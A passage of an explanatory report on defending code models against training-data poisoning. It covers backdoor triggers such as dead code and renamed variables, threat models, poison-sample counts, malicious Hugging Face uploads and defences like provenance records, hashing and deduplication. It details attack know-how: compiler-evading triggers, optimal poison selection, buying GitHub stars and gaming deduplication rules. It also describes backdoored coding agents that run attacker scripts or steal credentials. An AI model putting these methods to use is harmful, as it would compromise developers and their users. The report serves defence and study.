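# Defending code models against poisoned training code

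## How poisoned training code plants a backdoor in a code model

Code models are machine-learning systems that read or write software. They learn from large collections of existing code, most of it copied from public sites where anyone can publish. In data poisoning, an attacker publishes code designed to teach a future model behaviour its developers don't want. If that behaviour appears only under conditions the attacker chose, the model has a backdoor. Such a model can pass ordinary tests because they rarely include those conditions.

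Code-understanding models evaluate code, for example by predicting whether a C function contains a defect, whether two Java methods do the same job, or how high a function should rank in a code search. Code-generation models write code, for example to complete a half-written function, translate a program into another language or repair a bug. They include the coding assistants and agents that many programmers now use.

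### Where the training code comes from

Most code models learn in two stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict missing or upcoming tokens (words, symbols and fragments of words) in a huge general collection of code. In fine-tuning, developers train it further on a smaller dataset for one task. For instance, in *Show Me Your Code! Kill Code Poisoning*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025) fine-tune a defect detector on Devign, whose training set has 21,854 C functions, each labelled defective or not. *Securing Code Understanding* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual workflow, in which developers download a pretrained model and a task dataset from public hosts such as GitHub and Hugging Face, fine-tune the model on the dataset, and build the result into an application. Strangers' work can therefore enter at both stages.

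Almost anybody can get code into the datasets used to pretrain code models. Eight of the fifteen pretrained code models surveyed in *Comparing the Pre-trained Models of Source Code by Re-pre-training* (2026) learned from CodeSearchNet, a collection of functions and their documentation scraped from open-source repositories. A much larger collection, Hugging Face's *The Stack v3*, covers 224 million GitHub repositories. Its training version keeps 173 million of them, about 4.9 trillion tokens. Hugging Face required at least five stars (GitHub's equivalent of a "like") for forks, which are copies of other people's repositories, but set no minimum for original repositories. One of the first rows in the training set is a navigation-bar exercise with five commits and no stars. The documentation includes a warning that the dataset may contain malicious code.

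Some developers filter repositories by popularity. *daVinci-LLM* (2026) used only those with at least ten stars. This excludes abandoned coursework but probably not a determined attacker, because stars can be faked. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars in GitHub* (2024) identified 18,617 repositories with fake-star campaigns, involving some 301,000 accounts. Attackers can also plant code without a repository of their own. *Semantically-Equivalent Transformations-Based Backdoor Attacks against Neural Code Models* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists contributions to popular projects and snippets on developer forums as other routes. None of these routes requires access to the victim's computers.

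### The trigger and the target

The standard definition comes from Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi (2020), in *Backdoors in Neural Models of Source Code*. Let F be the trained model, x an input and y the correct output for it. A backdoor is a pair of operations. The trigger operation t turns x into a slightly different input t(x), and the target operation r turns y into the output the attacker wants, r(y). The backdoor's success rate is

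P[F(t(x)) = r(y)]

where the probability runs over ordinary pairs (x, y). In words: take a normal example, add the trigger, and see how often the model gives the attacker's answer.

To plant the backdoor, the attacker gets pairs of the form (t(x), r(y)) into the training set alongside the clean pairs (x, y). The developer then trains the model to reduce its error on every sample. For clean samples, this means learning something about how code works. For poisoned samples, the model can produce the attacker's answer by reacting to the trigger alone, because the trigger always comes with that answer and appears almost nowhere else in the data. Clean code lacks the trigger, so learning this shortcut barely affects the model's performance on it.

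The attacker's target, the output that the trigger should produce, can be fixed or varying. A fixed target is the same output for every triggered input, as when a malware classifier labels any program containing the trigger as safe. A varying target is an edited version of the correct answer. Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi tried both on models that predict a method's name from its body. Their fixed target was the name "create entry", and their varying target put the word "new" in front of the correct name. On Java code, with 1% of the training samples poisoned, the fixed target succeeded on 99.9% of triggered inputs, and the model's score on clean inputs did not change. The varying target succeeded on only 69.8% with 10% poisoned, and on about 18% for Python code. This is unsurprising, since the model has to work out the correct name before it can alter it. These were small recurrent networks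 from 2020, and a current model might well learn varying targets easily.

### One function, three versions

A trigger in code should leave the program working, or someone would notice. Here is a Python function in a clean version, a version with dead code and a version with a renamed variable:

```python
# clean
def square(x):
    r = x * x
    return r

# dead code added
def square(x):
    if random() < 0:
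        print("fail")
    r = x * x
    return r

# variable renamed
def square(x):
    r_rb = x * x
    return r_rb
```

All three versions return the same result. The second contains a dead-code trigger. Its condition is never true because `random()` yields a number between 0 and 1, so the message never appears. The third contains an identifier trigger, here a suffix on a variable name. Neither trigger harms anyone who runs the function, and the harm comes from what the attacker pairs it with in training.

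A dead-code trigger can be fixed, with the same lines in every poisoned sample, or generated from a grammar. In the second case a small set of rules assembles a new snippet for each sample: an `if` or a `while`, a condition that always comes out false, and a message to print or an error to raise. One might expect a model to struggle with a trigger that keeps changing. Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi found that it barely mattered. On the same Java task at 1% poisoning, grammar-generated triggers with the fixed target succeeded 97.2% of the time. The model evidently learned the family of snippets, and a defender who searches the training set for one suspicious string will miss most of the family. (Adaptive triggers go further and fit each change to the surrounding code.)

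Deleting dead code before training, as an optimising compiler does, removes crude triggers, such as a branch that runs only if 1 < 0, but misses conditions that are false for less obvious reasons. A sine never falls below −1, so code guarded by `sin(x) < -2` never runs, yet Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi report that clang/LLVM, an industrial compiler, failed to detect this even at its highest optimisation level. JBMC, a Java verifier that uses much heavier logical analysis, also failed to prove it. A compiler could be given a rule about sines, but no analysis can decide for every program whether a given branch will ever run, so an attacker could switch to another condition. Ye and colleagues call such inserted triggers relatively easy to thwart with static analysis and code review, which seems too optimistic given the sine example. Dead code doesn't prove poisoning either, because honest programmers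 also leave it behind. Sun and colleagues illustrate this with an unreachable print statement in a clean function.

### A wrong label and an unsafe habit

For example, a company might train a defect detector to review C code. An attacker could take functions with real flaws, add a trigger to them, and get them into the training set labeled "non-defective". The trained detector would still catch other flaws as well as any other detector, but it would pass flawed functions that contain the trigger. Anyone who knows the trigger could then get a vulnerability through review.

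In this example the training data contain a falsehood. A competent reviewer who examined one of the poisoned functions could see that its label is wrong. Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, call this dirty-label poisoning, and use clean-label for attacks in which a human would agree with every label. (If the attacker put the trigger into functions that really were sound, their "non-defective" labels would be correct.)

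The other example, from *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (Yan, Arora and colleagues, 2026), has no labels. A programmer is writing a web application with Flask, a Python framework, and asks a coding assistant to complete the function that displays a page. A clean model suggests `render_template()`, while a poisoned one suggests `jinja2.Template().render()`, which displays the page without Flask's built-in protections. Text that one visitor types into a form can then run as a script in other visitors' browsers. This is cross-site scripting, number 79 in the CWE catalogue of software weaknesses.

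Both lines are valid Python and fit the context. A generator learns by predicting code rather than labels, so checking for wrong labels won't reveal a training file that contains the unsafe line. The attacker may not need a trigger. In the backdoor version of the attack, the assistant suggests the unsafe line only when the trigger is present. In the other version, the attacker pairs the unsafe line with ordinary Flask code, and the assistant then suggests it to anyone who writes such code. Yan and colleagues call the second version "poisoning", but "triggerless poisoning" is clearer because the backdoor version also depends on poisoned data. Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi's notation can represent it if t is the operation that changes nothing, which Fendley and colleagues call an identity trigger. The success rate is then meaningful only over the relevant contexts, here functions that render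 a web page.

### Counting poison, damage and detection

Five measures appear in almost every study. Suppose the company with the defect detector has 20,000 training functions, 200 of which an attacker poisoned. It runs a filter over them and also tests a model trained on the unfiltered set.

| Measure | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning rate | Share of training samples that are poisoned | 200 of 20,000: 1% |
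| Recall | Share of poisoned samples that the filter flags | 180 of 200: 90% |
| False positive rate | Share of clean samples that the filter flags by mistake | 990 of 19,800: 5% |
| Attack success rate (ASR) | Share of triggered inputs on which the model gives the target | 970 of 1,000 flawed functions passed as safe: 97% |
| Clean accuracy | Share of untouched test inputs that the model judges correctly | 1,260 of 2,000: 63% |

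The filter caught 180 of the 200 poisoned functions, but it flagged 1,170 functions in total, so only about 15% of those it flagged were poisoned. Because clean samples far outnumber poisoned ones, even a low false positive rate can produce more false alarms than correct detections. To learn whether the 20 remaining poisoned functions matter, the company has to retrain the model on the filtered data and measure the ASR again, which gives the ASR after defence. Some tasks need a different measure. Code search, for example, has no single target label, so Sun and colleagues measure how high the attacker's snippet ranks in the results.

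An attack success rate (ASR) of zero is often the wrong goal for a defence. When Sun and colleagues trained a defect detector on clean data, it still gave the attacker's answer on 30.82% of triggered inputs, against 99.24% for the poisoned model. An imperfect detector passes many flawed functions even without a backdoor, so a defence in this case can only be expected to bring the ASR down to about 31%. Clean training can also produce behaviour that resembles a planted backdoor. Chen and colleagues searched normally trained code models for patterns that push the answer towards a chosen output, and found them to be common across 44 combinations of model, task and target. They attribute these "natural backdoors" partly to accidental correlations in the data, for example between a variable name and a label. Natural backdoors were weaker than planted ones, but their existence means that trigger-like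 behaviour alone does not prove that a model was poisoned.

The poisoning rate can also mislead because an attacker may need about as many poisoned samples for a large corpus as for a small one. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, pretrained general language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters with a backdoor that made them write gibberish after a trigger phrase. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant the backdoor, and 100 were not. For the largest model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

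Poisoning a model with 250 documents does not always work. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports an ASR of 0% in all runs that used this number of documents to plant a more complicated backdoor, meant for models that act as agents, in models of up to 4 billion parameters. The amount of clean data can matter too, in both directions. The fine-tuning experiments in *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) aimed to make a model answer Michael in German without changing its responses to control prompts. Alongside 100,000 clean examples, Qwen3-8B, an open model, learned this from 500 poisoned examples but not from 400. With 100,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, it showed the behaviour at most 4% of the time. None of these experiments concerned a defect detector or a Flask application, so the thresholds may not carry over to code. They are still reason enough to ask for the number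 of poisoned samples and the size of the dataset when a study gives only a percentage.

### Where a defender can step in

Before training, a defender can check where code came from and filter out suspicious samples. Some filters need a trained model, including Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi's, which searches the model's internal representations for traces of the trigger. During training, the defender can change the procedure so that the model learns shortcuts more slowly. After training, the defender can audit the model and perhaps repair it. Once the model is in use, the defender can screen its inputs and outputs.

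The literature's labels for these stages can be slightly misleading. A "pre-training defence" is applied before any kind of training, including fine-tuning, and isn't specific to the pretraining stage. "Post-training" defences often include screening inputs to a deployed model. For example, *Security of Language Models for Code* (2024), a literature review, classifies as post-training a method that hides one line of the input at a time and checks for an abrupt change in the model's answer.

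Few defenders can act at every stage. Chen and colleagues assume a defender who holds the training data, watches the training, inspects the model and sees what users send to it, such as a company that fine-tunes and runs its own detector. Yan and colleagues design their audit for a defender with far less access, such as a firm that rents a coding assistant over the internet. This defender can send the model prompts and read the code that comes back, but cannot see its parameters or training data.

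## Deciding which attacker to defend against

Few defenders can act at every stage, so each has to decide which attackers to defend against. Security engineers use the term "threat model" for a description of what an attacker can alter, what they know about the victim and what they want. For a code model, the most important part of this description is how the poison reaches the model, because that largely determines how many samples an attacker can plant and who could notice them.

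### Routes into a model

Attackers need the least access when they plant poisoned code in public repositories and web pages, which model developers collect for pretraining. In *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks on Code Models via Trigger-Neutralized Counterfactual Scoring*, Lee, Tsai and colleagues (2026) call this setting "poison-only", meaning that the attacker contributes samples but controls nothing else about the training. The samples must make it through data collection, and their trigger must be rare enough that ordinary users don't set it off. Filtering by repository popularity stops some of these attackers, but others get past the filter by buying stars.

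*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* is good evidence against relying on later training with clean data to remove the effects of poisoning. The researchers pretrained models on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned, then trained them on only clean data to act as agents that run commands in a terminal. The trigger was a file path containing a particular company's name, which a victim's own request could easily include. For 92.7% of requests with this trigger, the 4-billion-parameter agent produced a command to download and run the attacker's script in at least one of 32 attempts. With a rare string of characters as the trigger, the figure was 10.5%. Poisoned and clean models scored within a point of each other on general benchmarks after pretraining, so those tests did not reveal the poisoning.

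Third-party fine-tuning sets are much smaller than pretraining corpora, so the same number of poisoned samples makes up a larger share. These sets may come from a contractor or from a stranger's account on a public host. For coding agents, a training example is often a record of a whole task, with every command the agent ran. *Kerkoporta* (2026) uses records of about 2,400 correctly solved tasks, which a stronger model produced in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. One of the planted behaviours deletes the agent's working files and ends the task. A reviewer who checks only whether each task reached the right answer could easily miss a harmful command in the record.

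Instead of tampering with other people's training, an attacker can publish a checkpoint, a saved copy of a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training). In *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, the security company AISLE reports that its researcher fine-tuned a backdoor into five open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The models inserted the payload every time they were asked to change a file in the Linux kernel, and behaved normally on every other task the researcher tried. An ordinary job triggers the backdoor, so a buyer who never tests the model on kernel code would see nothing odd.

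Backdooring a model is cheap. In July 2026 Katie Paxton-Fear, described in TechNews' *AI 投毒成本低到嚇人* (2026) as a security lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University and an advocate for the security company Semgrep, backdoored an open-weight model for under $100. Priyadarshini's *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* (2026) reports that it took about an hour. ThreatCluster's *AI Supply Chain Attacks and Model Poisoning Threats* (2026) adds that she used ten malicious training examples and that the backdoor allowed remote code execution, meaning an attacker could run commands on someone else's machine. *The quietest backdoor runs on your own GPU*, by slabb, describes a cheaper demonstration, in which the security company ProjectDiscovery spent under $50 on a 7-billion-parameter model that stole credentials when a trigger phrase appeared and otherwise worked normally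 in a coding agent.

An attacker can backdoor a checkpoint without poisoning any data. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes adding a hidden payload to a capable agent model by editing fewer than ten neurons. The technique, called Lazarus, requires no retraining (Pogorelec, 2026, *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*). A supplier could therefore show a buyer a clean training set and still deliver a backdoored model. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft account of supply-chain attacks on coding agents, describes how poison in either datasets or checkpoints can lead to remote code execution.

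Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) found in *LLM Hypnosis* that an attacker can poison a model through user feedback, even though users can only rate what the model wrote. The attacker steers the model into producing the answer they want and then upvotes it. If the provider later trains on the ratings, the model becomes more likely to give that answer to everyone. This poisoning is triggerless, and the targeted answers included insecure code, invented facts and false financial news.

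The experiments in *LLM Hypnosis* used 7-billion-parameter models and, in the main set-up, 2,000 training examples, 200 of them poisoned. As an upper bound, Hillel and colleagues also inserted poisoned examples directly, which an ordinary user couldn't do. The model then picked the false statement in 97% of multiple-choice trials. A 10% share of malicious feedback seems high for a large provider, since it would mean 100,000 malicious ratings in every million. But if the count matters more than the share, as Souly and colleagues found, a large volume of honest feedback offers less protection than that percentage suggests.

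### What each defender can do

Defenders fall roughly into four groups. A corpus owner collects the data and trains a model from scratch. A fine-tuner takes somebody else's pretrained model and trains it further on a dataset they can read. A downloader runs a finished model on their own machines. A customer sends requests to a model that somebody else hosts.

| Kind of defence | Corpus owner | Fine-tuner | Downloader | Customer |
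|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check and filter training data | Yes | Fine-tuning set only | No | No |
| Change how the model trains | Yes | Fine-tuning only | No | No |
| Inspect weights and representations | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Repair the model | Yes | Yes | Yes, with suitable data and computing power | No |
| Probe the model with test prompts | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Screen inputs and outputs | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, on their own side |
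| Trace an incident to training samples | Yes | Fine-tuning set only | No | No |

A company can hold several positions at once, for example by fine-tuning its own defect detector while renting a coding assistant, and it needs a separate threat model for each. A fine-tuner who uses a provider's hosted service may never receive the weights, in which case the rows that depend on them do not apply.

Fine-tuners can't see what happened to a model before they received it. Clean fine-tuning data therefore doesn't guarantee a clean model, as the terminal agents showed. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) cites a similar finding from Anthropic that several kinds of safety training failed to remove backdoors researchers had planted.

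Sources disagree about how much a downloader gains from having the weights. Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026) argues that they gain little, because an analyst can work out what an ordinary program does without its source code, but nobody can do this with a large model's weights. In a reply, flyingpenguin's *Why Semgrep Is Wrong About Open Weights* points to Anthropic's probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations. The probes scored above 99% on AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random bad case above a random good one. But they were tested on models that Anthropic had backdoored itself, so they may do worse on a stranger's backdoor. Microsoft reports that frontier agents can spot the anomalous weight edits in its own demonstration. Access to the weights makes more tests possible, but a model that passes them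 could still have a backdoor.

flyingpenguin makes a stronger point about tampered copies. Any change to a model file changes its hash, a short fingerprint computed from the contents. A downloader who checks the hash against the official release will therefore notice if someone has substituted an altered version. The check can't reveal a backdoor that was already in the official release. Customers don't even have this protection, since a provider can replace the model behind a service without telling them, and an audit from last month may concern a different model.

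### How many poisoned samples are enough

Souly and colleagues needed 250 documents at every model size to teach a model to produce gibberish. That number is the most widely quoted, but it shouldn't be taken as the number needed to poison a coding assistant. Insecure code is harder to teach than gibberish because a planted vulnerability has to fit the program around it.

The terminal agents needed far more poisoned documents. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, a poisoning rate of 0.1% meant about 500,000 documents. With 2,500 documents, or 0.0005% of the corpus, the 4-billion-parameter agent produced the attacker's command on 1.4% of triggered prompts, again counting a prompt as a success if any of 32 attempts succeeded. The exact figures mean little, because that result comes from a single training run and a run with twenty times as much poison reached only 0.8%. Both runs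 used the weaker trigger, the rare string. The file-path trigger might hold up better at low rates, but the team didn't test it there.

Attack success rose with model size in every configuration. With the file-path trigger and 0.1% poison, it went from 13.1% at 0.6 billion parameters to 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion. Commercial models are much larger, and it would be unwise to assume that their size protects them, but results from three small models can't establish how vulnerable the larger ones are.

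Poisoning a model during fine-tuning can require much less poisoned data. A study presented at the software-engineering conference ASE in November 2025 planted backdoors in code summarisers (models that describe in words what a piece of code does) using 20 poisoned samples out of 454,451, or about 0.004%. Earlier work on backdoors in large code models had gone no lower than 0.1%, which would be about 454 samples in this dataset. A common defence removed none of the 20 poisoned samples.

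Most experiments pick the samples to poison at random. Lee and colleagues asked how much an attacker gains by choosing them carefully, favouring samples in which the trigger itself does most to push a model towards the target. They tested defect detection at a poisoning rate of 0.1%, which would be about 22 functions in a training set the size of Devign. With one fixed dead-code trigger, the results were roughly as follows:

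| Training data | ASR |
|---|---|
| No poison | 56.7% |
| 0.1% poison, random samples | 60.6% |
| 0.1% poison, chosen samples | 70.7% |

The chosen samples added 14 points compared with the unpoisoned detector, while the random ones added only about 4. So a defender who tests a filter against random samples at such low rates may be testing it against an attack that barely works.

Careful selection made more difference in clone detection, the task of deciding whether two pieces of code do the same thing. There, the chosen samples pushed the ASR above 90% with dead-code triggers. Keeping the model's architecture secret is a weak defence, because the ASR fell by at most 3 points when the victim's architecture differed from the one used to choose the samples.

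Paxton-Fear's ten examples are not comparable with any of these numbers because she ran the fine-tuning herself. She could choose the rest of the training data and how long to train, which someone who slips ten files into another company's dataset cannot do.

To see what these counts mean for a defender, suppose a company fine-tunes on 80,000 files and an attacker has planted 20 of them. The poisoning rate is

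20 / 80,000 = 0.00025 = 0.025%

Researchers tested most defences at poisoning rates between 1% and 10%, which in this dataset would mean 800 to 8,000 poisoned files. A filter that performs well at those rates may find almost nothing at 0.025%, or 20 files, and the company can't tell from the published results how it would perform there. One patient person could plausibly publish 20 files, but publishing 8,000 would be a conspicuous campaign.

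### Demonstrations and real attacks

Almost all the attacks above are demonstrations in which researchers poisoned their own models. In July 2026 Semgrep wrote that there was no public evidence of anyone deliberately poisoning a widely used open model. No confirmed case of a code model backdoored through its training data seems to have been reported since. The lack of known cases is less reassuring than it would be for ordinary malware, because a model with a successful backdoor passes normal tests and the insecure line it suggests looks like a programmer's mistake.

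However, attackers do upload malicious model files. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) reports on five found by malware researchers at malspark, who scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face. People had downloaded the five models 2,428 times by November 27, 2026. Two had a remote-access trojan, a program that lets an attacker control the computer, appended after the model's weights. The other three were designed to make coding agents download and run a script whenever a user typed "What is".

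That last behaviour has a trigger and a target, much like a backdoor, but it came from an instruction in the chat template rather than from training. The template is a small script in the model file that formats each prompt before the model receives it. Filtering the training data or fine-tuning the weights wouldn't have stopped the behaviour, but reading the template would have revealed the instruction.

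Attackers also target the software around the model. Microsoft's *Inside a malicious Claude Code-branded extension and its persistent SSH backdoor* (2026) analyses a fake extension for the code editor Cursor that gave its makers lasting remote access to the victim's machine. ServiceNow's *Down the rabbit hole of back doors in the AI supply chain* compares the risk to AI with the SolarWinds and XZ Utils incidents, where attackers hid malicious code inside trusted software. The XZ Utils attacker spent years earning the maintainers' trust, so it would be a mistake to dismiss training-data attacks just because they take patience.

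A tampered model file is the most pressing threat to a downloader because tampering takes little effort, attackers already do it, and checking the file's source, hash and template is easy. A fine-tuner who takes code from strangers should also plan for an attacker with a few dozen well-chosen samples. A corpus owner has to consider larger campaigns, since one poisoned pretraining run can reach every fine-tuner, downloader and customer downstream. Customers can do little about these attacks except test the code the model writes and limit what it can do on their machines.

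## Checking where training code comes from and removing duplicates

A company that collects its own corpus, or fine-tunes on a dataset it can read, can start defending its model by controlling what enters the training data. It first records each file's source and hash, then freezes the collection so that nobody can change it unnoticed. Next, it filters out untrustworthy repositories, then removes exact and near duplicates. It checks the hashes again just before training and keeps the records for as long as the model is in use.

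These steps block some attackers, force others to work harder, and make it possible to find the rest of an attacker's files once one has been discovered, but none of them can detect a backdoor.

### What to record

| Record | Example | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Source | A named repository on GitHub | Finding everything else from the same publisher |
| Commit | The identifier of one saved version | Recovering the exact code |
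| Path | The file's place in the repository | Finding the file again |
| Content hash | A SHA-256 hash | Detecting later changes |
| Collection date | 3 March 2026 | Finding files collected during a known attack |
| Removed copies | 14 copies, with their sources | Seeing who else published the same code |

Recording the commit matters because a repository's contents can change while its name stays the same. In Git, the version-control system behind GitHub, a branch such as "main" is a label that the owner can move to a different commit, and the owner can also rewrite the history. A record that gives only the branch and the date may therefore lead to different code later.

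Software Heritage, a non-profit archive of public source code, avoids this problem. It holds more than 443 million repositories, according to *Does AI-Assisted Development Homogenize Software?* (2026). Archiving a repository again adds a new snapshot without altering the earlier ones. Each archived object has a SWHID, an identifier that the archive computes from the object's content. SWHIDs became an ISO standard in 2025, and they keep working when a hosting site closes. *From Code Archival to Knowledge Graph* (2026) gives the examples of Gitorious and Google Code, whose repositories the archive saved when the sites shut down.

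Identical files have the same SWHID wherever they appear, so the identifier alone can't show who published a file. *The Software Heritage Open Science Ecosystem* (2023) describes optional additions to the identifier that record where the archive found the file and which lines are of interest. A defender needs the recorded origin, because knowing who the attacker is helps an investigation more than knowing that the file exists.

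In *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2*, Lozhkov, Li and colleagues (2024) describe building The Stack v2, an open code corpus, from a Software Heritage dataset dated 6 September 2023, using the latest commit on each GitHub repository's main branch. They released the SWHIDs of the source code, so outsiders can look up the code used to train the StarCoder 2 models. They also let developers withdraw their code before training, and removed 22,066 files from 1,561 repositories. A company that discovers an attacker's account could use the same kind of records to delete everything the account contributed. However, the SWHIDs cover only the source code, and the models were also trained on documentation websites and forum answers.

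### What a hash proves

A matching hash proves only that a training file, like a model file, has not changed since someone computed the hash. If the file already contained a dead-code trigger or insecure Flask code, the hash will still match.

Hashes stop attackers who swap files after collection. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed how easy such swaps were for image datasets. Many of these datasets were lists of web addresses, and each user downloaded the images separately. Anyone who bought an expired domain on the list could therefore serve different images from the ones the maintainers had seen. For $60, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two large image collections. For $1,000, an attacker could have controlled between 0.02% and 0.79% of the images in each of ten datasets.

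Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning. They proposed publishing a SHA-256 hash with each address and discarding any download whose hash doesn't match. The maintainers of six of the datasets adopted this check, and the researchers added it to the most popular download tool.

Checking files against their original hashes is very effective against swapped files, but it can also discard a lot of harmless data. Of 3.3 million images in a dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, and only 1.1 million of those matched their original hashes. Honest websites resize and re-encode their images, which changes the hash.

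Code should fare much better, because hosting sites have no reason to alter source files and a Git commit identifier is a hash that depends on the content. The main loss comes from deleted repositories, and a defender can avoid it by keeping a private copy. The deduplicated Stack v2 has 784 million files in 32 popular languages, which take up about 6.5 terabytes. A SHA-256 hash takes 32 bytes, so storing one for each file would add only 25 gigabytes.

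The second check, just before training, guards against an attacker who has gained access to the company's own storage. It works only if the hashes are kept where the attacker can't change them, since otherwise the attacker could replace both a file and its hash.

### Waiting before training

A frozen copy also preserves any poison present when it was made. Carlini and colleagues showed this with Wikipedia, which published snapshots on a known schedule and copied its articles in a fixed order. An attacker could predict, usually to within about half an hour, when a particular article would be copied. A malicious edit made just before then would stay in the snapshot even if an editor reverted it minutes later. They conservatively estimated that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles this way, ignoring obstacles such as limits on how fast one person can edit.

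The researchers proposed copying the articles in random order, or holding a snapshot back while trusted moderators correct it. Waiting a day instead of five minutes would let editors catch 90% of malicious edits instead of 50%.

A code collector can likewise freeze the collection, wait a few weeks, then drop any repository that has since been deleted from its host. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024) found that 90% of repositories with fake-star campaigns had disappeared by January 2025, compared with 5% of a random sample of repositories with at least 50 stars. For 84% of the campaign repositories, all recorded activity fell within ten days, so a few weeks would probably be long enough to catch many of them. The drawbacks are the delay and the loss of some honest repositories whose owners deleted them.

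The waiting period should apply to commits as well as repositories. One repository in the study looked like an ordinary machine-learning project for six months before its owner added a link to malware. A collector who checked only the repository's age would have trusted the new commit.

Waiting does not protect against a patient attacker whose code looks normal. Most of the deleted repositories were disguised malware, as far as He and colleagues could tell from the repositories' names and from similar ones still online. GitHub's moderators have no reason to remove a working web application that uses an unsafe function.

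### What a star is worth

Many collectors use GitHub stars to decide which repositories to trust. *daVinci-LLM* required ten stars, and a stricter collector might ask for 100. In July 2024, He and colleagues listed seven sellers who charged between $0.10 and $1.62 per star, so 100 stars cost between $10 and $162. One seller sold stars in batches of 20 at $0.12 per star, so getting past a ten-star minimum would cost $2.40.

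To measure the trade, He and colleagues built StarScout, a tool that searches GitHub's public activity records for two patterns. One is an account that stars a single repository and does almost nothing else. The other is a group of at least 50 accounts that star the same repositories within the same 30-day windows. The tool found about 6 million suspected fake stars from July 2019 to December 2024. Fake stars made up at most 1% of all stars in any month, but they were concentrated in repositories that a popularity filter would favor. In July 2024, 16.66% of the repositories that gained at least 50 stars had a fake-star campaign.

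StarScout found 81% of the repositories in a known malware campaign, so it is worth running on a corpus. It flags a repository for a fake-star campaign only if more than 50 suspected fake stars arrived in one month, because sellers often deal in batches of 50 or more. It would therefore miss the $2.40 purchase, and it is more useful with a cutoff of 100 stars than with a cutoff of ten. It can also make mistakes, and He and colleagues warn against treating a match as proof of fraud.

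A high star cutoff excludes nearly all repositories. The study's data cover 331 million repositories and 326 million stars, so at most 1% of the repositories can have received at least 100 stars in the period. Most of the excluded code is presumably not malicious, though not all of it is good.

He and colleagues advise against basing important decisions on star counts alone. Genuine use by other projects is probably a better signal. Only about 1% of the campaign repositories had packages in the public registries from which programmers install software, and about 70% of those packages had no other package depending on them. Issues, comments and proposed changes were also rare in campaign repositories, although AI agents can now produce all three easily. These signals don't help when an attacker contributes poisoned code to a legitimately popular project.

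Malware scanning covers a different risk. Lozhkov and colleagues scanned 654 million files with ClamAV, an antivirus program, and removed 59,442 of them, or 0.009%. Antivirus software looks for known malicious programs, so it is unlikely to flag a renamed variable or a single insecure line.

### How near-duplicate removal works

Exact duplicates are easy to find because they have the same hash. But an attacker can change a file's hash by adding a single space, so near-duplicate removal measures how much two files have in common.

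Lozhkov and colleagues compared files by their 5-grams, which are runs of five consecutive tokens. If A and B are the sets of 5-grams in two files, their Jaccard similarity is

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

or the number of 5-grams they share divided by the number of different 5-grams in the two files together. The team set the threshold at 0.7. Suppose two files have 300 different 5-grams each and share 280. Together they have 320, so their similarity is 280/320 = 0.875 and one of them goes. If they shared only 240, the similarity would be 240/360, or about 0.67, and both would stay.

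Comparing every pair in a corpus of 654 million files would take about 200 quadrillion comparisons. MinHash and locality-sensitive hashing avoid this. MinHash gives each file a short fingerprint. It applies a hash function to all the file's 5-grams and keeps the smallest result, then repeats this with other hash functions. For each function, the chance that two files have the same smallest result equals their Jaccard similarity. Locality-sensitive hashing then uses the fingerprints to sort files into groups, so that similar files usually end up together.

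Removing duplicates requires a rule for which copy to keep. Lozhkov and colleagues favoured the one from the repository with more stars and forks, which helps to keep files from the same project together. But fake stars could also be used to exploit this rule. Someone who copies an obscure file, alters it slightly and buys a few stars could get the altered version kept and the original removed. Keeping the earliest known version would be safer, as long as the date comes from an archive, since people can backdate Git commits.

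Near-duplicate removal can miss poisoned copies of short functions. A dead-code trigger barely changes a 500-line file, but it can make up half of a three-line function, and the poisoned copies may then fall below the similarity threshold. In labelled datasets, near-duplicate removal can delete examples the model needs. A flawed C function and its corrected version may differ by one line, and a defect detector needs both to learn the difference. For these datasets, it makes more sense to have someone review near duplicates with conflicting labels than to delete them automatically. Some will be genuine repairs, and others may be flawed functions that an attacker has relabelled as sound.

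### Testing poison without near duplicates

In *Generalized Adversarial Code-Suggestions*, Rubel, Noppel and Wressnegger (2024) tested how much one kind of attack depends on copying. They poisoned a code-generation model to suggest insecure Python in files with a chosen comment, such as a licence notice. The insecure line never appeared in full in the training data, which hid it from static analysis.

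For each vulnerability, Rubel and colleagues copied 40 files 210 times each with small variations, making 8,400 samples at a poisoning rate of 2%. They left one copy in seven unaltered so that the model would still write secure code without the trigger. If near-duplicate removal kept one file from each group, 40 samples would remain and the poisoning rate would fall to about 0.01%. They accept that removing near-duplicates would mitigate the attack, but they didn't run a deduplication tool to measure the effect.

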